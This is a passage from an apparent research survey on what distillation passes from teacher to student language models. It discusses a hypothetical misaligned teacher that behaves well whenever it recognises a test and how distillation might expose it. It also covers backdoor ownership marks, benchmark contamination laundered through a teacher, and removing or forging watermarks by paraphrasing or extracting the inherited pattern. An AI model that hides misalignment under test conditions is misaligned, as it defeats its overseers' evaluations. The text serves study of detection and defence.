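Breadth doesn't guarantee transfer either. Blank and colleagues point out that subliminal learning transmits some traits but not others, and in their experiments it occurred only with low-rank training such as LoRA. Benchmark knowledge and refusals also differ in more than breadth, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. A student can gain a few points on a test by guessing slightly better, but its refusal rate changes only when a refusal becomes more likely than an answer. Measuring $\bar D$ for both teachers on the same transfer data would test the explanation more directly.

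### Making use of either outcome

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, look for a way to benefit from distillation whether or not a hidden property passes to the student. They consider a powerful model that may be misaligned but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. A developer distils it into a weaker student that starts out harmless. If the misalignment passes to the student, the student may hide it less well, which would give the developer evidence about the teacher. If it doesn't pass, the student may gain useful abilities and remain harmless.

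To expose the teacher, they recommend using its checkpoint from before reinforcement learning as the student, because the gain in confessions largely disappeared when the student had a different base model. To extract only the teacher's abilities, they developed methods that kept the usual gains from distillation while greatly reducing the transfer of an animal preference. That preference stood in for misalignment, so the result doesn't show that the methods would block a more dangerous trait.

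### Two meanings of laundering

People use "laundering" for two ways of hiding a model's history through distillation. In the first, someone who copies a model without permission may want the copy to lose its ownership mark, a hidden feature that lets the owner recognise the model. This succeeds if the student doesn't inherit the mark.

In *Data Laundering*, distillation passes the hidden property to the student and disguises its source. A teacher memorises a test, then the student learns from the teacher using ordinary medical questions. Anyone who searches the student's training data for test questions finds none, so the student's high score looks like real ability. This can happen by accident when a developer doesn't know what the teacher was trained on. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji suggest choosing teachers with known training data and using private tests with unpublished answers. Private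 tests help only if the teacher hasn't seen them, and they make it harder for outsiders to find errors in the questions.

### Which ownership marks survive?

A common ownership mark for language models is a backdoor that makes the model give a fixed answer to a secret question. According to *FPEdit* (2025), the mark's survival through distillation depends critically on whether the transfer data includes the secret questions and answers. A thief has no reason to include them, so the mark has the usual weakness of a rare trigger. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem in image classifiers by tying the mark to patterns in ordinary photographs, though this reduced accuracy somewhat.

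A text watermark, by contrast, is a broad property. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" tokens and others, differently after each context, and the model slightly favors green tokens. If half of all tokens are green, an ordinary text of 200 tokens has about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of 7. A count of 130 is more than four standard deviations higher and would occur by chance in about one in 90,000 texts.

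A student trained on such text learns some of the same preference. With enough text, a detector can find even a weak trace. If 55% of a student's tokens are green, 200 tokens are weak evidence, but 20,000 tokens put the count 14 standard deviations above chance. This is how earlier studies cited in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) could report p-values below $10^{-30}$, even with prompts outside the student's training data.

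Newer tests have mostly confirmed that these marks pass to students:

- In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), Llama 3 8B trained on 40,000 texts from each of two watermarked teachers with a different internal design. The detector flagged 79.2% and 81.1% of the students' texts, compared with 1.4% and 1.3% for students of unmarked teachers.
- In *TextSeal* (2026), three kinds of watermark passed through written reasoning. The test excluded tokens that the student could simply have copied from its prompt.
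- *MarkTune* (2025) covers a watermark built into the model's weights. After logit distillation into a student of the same size, the detection rate fell only from 98.2% to 91.6%. The experiment didn't include smaller students.

Owners can also choose a mark that a student is more likely to learn. The method in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) uses a separate model to predict which tokens will best teach a student to favor the green list, and makes the teacher choose those tokens more often.

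A thief can try to remove a watermark by paraphrasing the teacher's answers before training on them. Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026), in *Asking Back*, cite recent work in which this removed the watermark but kept the knowledge. They propose putting the watermark in the teacher's conversational habits instead, for example by having the teacher sometimes end an answer with a follow-up question. The question may survive paraphrasing even if every token changes, although a thief who noticed the habit could delete the questions.

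A watermark that passes to students also becomes easier to forge. *DITTO* (2025) describes an attack that trains an open model on a watermarked model's text, then extracts the inherited pattern so the attacker can imitate it. Text with a company's watermark may therefore come from the company's model, a student of it, or an attacker trying to make the company look responsible.
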